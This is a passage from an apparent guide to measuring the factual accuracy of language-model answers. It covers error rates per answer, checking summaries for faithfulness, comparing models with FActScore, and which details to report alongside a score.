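An average also does not show how many patients receive a bad answer. If 200 answers contain ten claims each and 40 of the 2,000 claims are wrong, factual precision is 98 per cent. Those errors would misinform 10 patients if they came four to an answer, or 40 patients if they came one to an answer. The clinic should therefore report the share of answers with at least one serious error, and have doctors define "serious".

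The FEVER score is useful for testing the checker. Staff could write a few hundred claims from the guidelines, some true, some false and some that the guidelines don't settle, and record the sentences that justify each verdict. The clinic should not rely on a checker whose FEVER score is far below its label accuracy. Staff should phrase true and false claims the same way so that the checker can't guess the verdict from the wording.

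The clinic also needs to know how often the service declines to answer and whether the guidelines contained an answer in those cases. For a sample of questions, doctors could list what a complete answer must include, such as a warning about combining two drugs. SelfCheckGPT could help staff decide which claims to check first among those the guidelines don't cover, but staff should never approve a claim for patients because its doubt score is low. G-Eval could rate how clear and suitably worded the answers are.

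A public benchmark such as HealthBench Professional, which tests models on the kinds of tasks clinicians use them for, can help the clinic choose the underlying model. OpenAI reports scores of 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer answers have more chances to meet the marking criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The test doesn't cover the clinic's own search program or documents, so it can't replace the checks above.

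### A summariser of company reports

When a model summarises a report, the evaluator should measure faithfulness, because the summary is judged against that report. Suppose a company's report lists revenue of £340 million for the year and £95 million for the last quarter, and the summary lists £95 million as the year's revenue. A check that only looks for matching figures would miss the error, because £95 million appears in the report. The evaluator should split the summary into claims that keep each figure with its unit and period, then check every claim against the report. Ordinary software can compare many of the figures without a judge model.

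G-Eval suits the other qualities, such as coherence and relevance, but the evaluator should not average them with consistency:

| Summary | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance | Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.25 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Summary A, which is better written but less faithful, has the better average. A safer method is to first reject any summary with a contradicted or unsupported claim, then use G-Eval's ratings to choose among the rest. The judge model should come from a different developer than the summariser, since models can favour their own output.

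A summary of a company's report can be faithful to the source and still leave out a profit warning. Relevance ratings may catch this, but checking the summary against a list of points an analyst would expect is more reliable. Neither check can show that the company's own figures are right.

SelfCheckGPT adds little here, because checking a summary against the report gives better evidence than comparing it with more summaries by the same model. TruthfulQA is also a poor guide to choosing the summariser. The FACTS Leaderboard's test on supplied documents is closer to the task.

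### A comparison of two new models

To compare two models on long factual answers, an evaluator should give both the same prompts and score their answers with the same splitting method, judge model and source. Even then, the models can differ greatly in ways the score alone doesn't show. The table gives Min and colleagues' figures for biographies, with ChatGPT as the judge, except for the last two rows, which are estimates calculated from the others.

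| | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 73.1% | 71.6% |
| Prompts answered | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Facts per answer | 60.8 | 37.0 |
| Supported facts per prompt | About 39 | About 22 |
| Unsupported facts per prompt | About 14 | About 9 |

The two models have almost the same precision, but GPT-4 gives about 17 more supported facts per prompt and about 5 more unsupported ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. A researcher who will check every fact might prefer GPT-4, while someone who will publish the text without checking it might prefer the other model because it makes fewer errors.

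The same trade-off appears in newer models. In a newsletter about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, karozieminski reports that the model's individual claims were about 23 per cent better than GPT-5.4's, but that the chance of an answer containing any mistake fell by only 3 per cent, because the answers contained more facts. For example, if each of ten claims independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, 40 per cent of answers contain an error. If that chance falls by 23 per cent, to 3.85 per cent, but the number of claims rises to 13, the share is still 40 per cent.

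The number of prompts matters most when the models' scores are close. Min and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their 500 people and found that the ranking of twelve models and human writers mostly held, with less variation in larger samples, but those models differed widely. Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 500 prompts, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a gap of 1.5 points could be due to chance. The choice of judge can also change which of two close models scores higher, as it did with GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Min and colleagues recommend scoring new models with both versions of their estimator and reporting how well the two agree.

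The models' settings have to match too. Fortune (2026) quotes a disclaimer from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model's scores "are the maximum at any effort". Effort is how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Comparing such a score with another model's result at one fixed setting would favour Astra. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that Astra's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

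SimpleQA Verified would be a sensible second test because it covers short answers and counts wrong answers separately from refusals. If users will have web search, the evaluator should also run the long-answer test with search on. TruthfulQA is worth adding if misconceptions are a particular concern, but a small difference in scores between two modern chat models means little.

### What to report beside the score

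Anyone who publishes a factuality score should give enough detail for a reader to tell whether another score is comparable. For a measure like FActScore, that means at least the abstention rate, the number of facts, the judge model and its version, the splitting method, and the source and its date. The evaluator should also have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, and report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. An entry for an invented model might read:

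> Model A received 500 biography prompts, at its default effort and with web search off, and declined 6 per cent of them. Its answers averaged 30 facts, of which 81 per cent were supported (standard error 0.9 points). One named model version split the answers into facts, and another judged those facts against a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 November 2026. Both sets of instructions are attached. The score includes no length penalty. On 300 facts that two people also checked, the judge accepted 94 per cent of the supported facts and 15 per cent of the unsupported ones.
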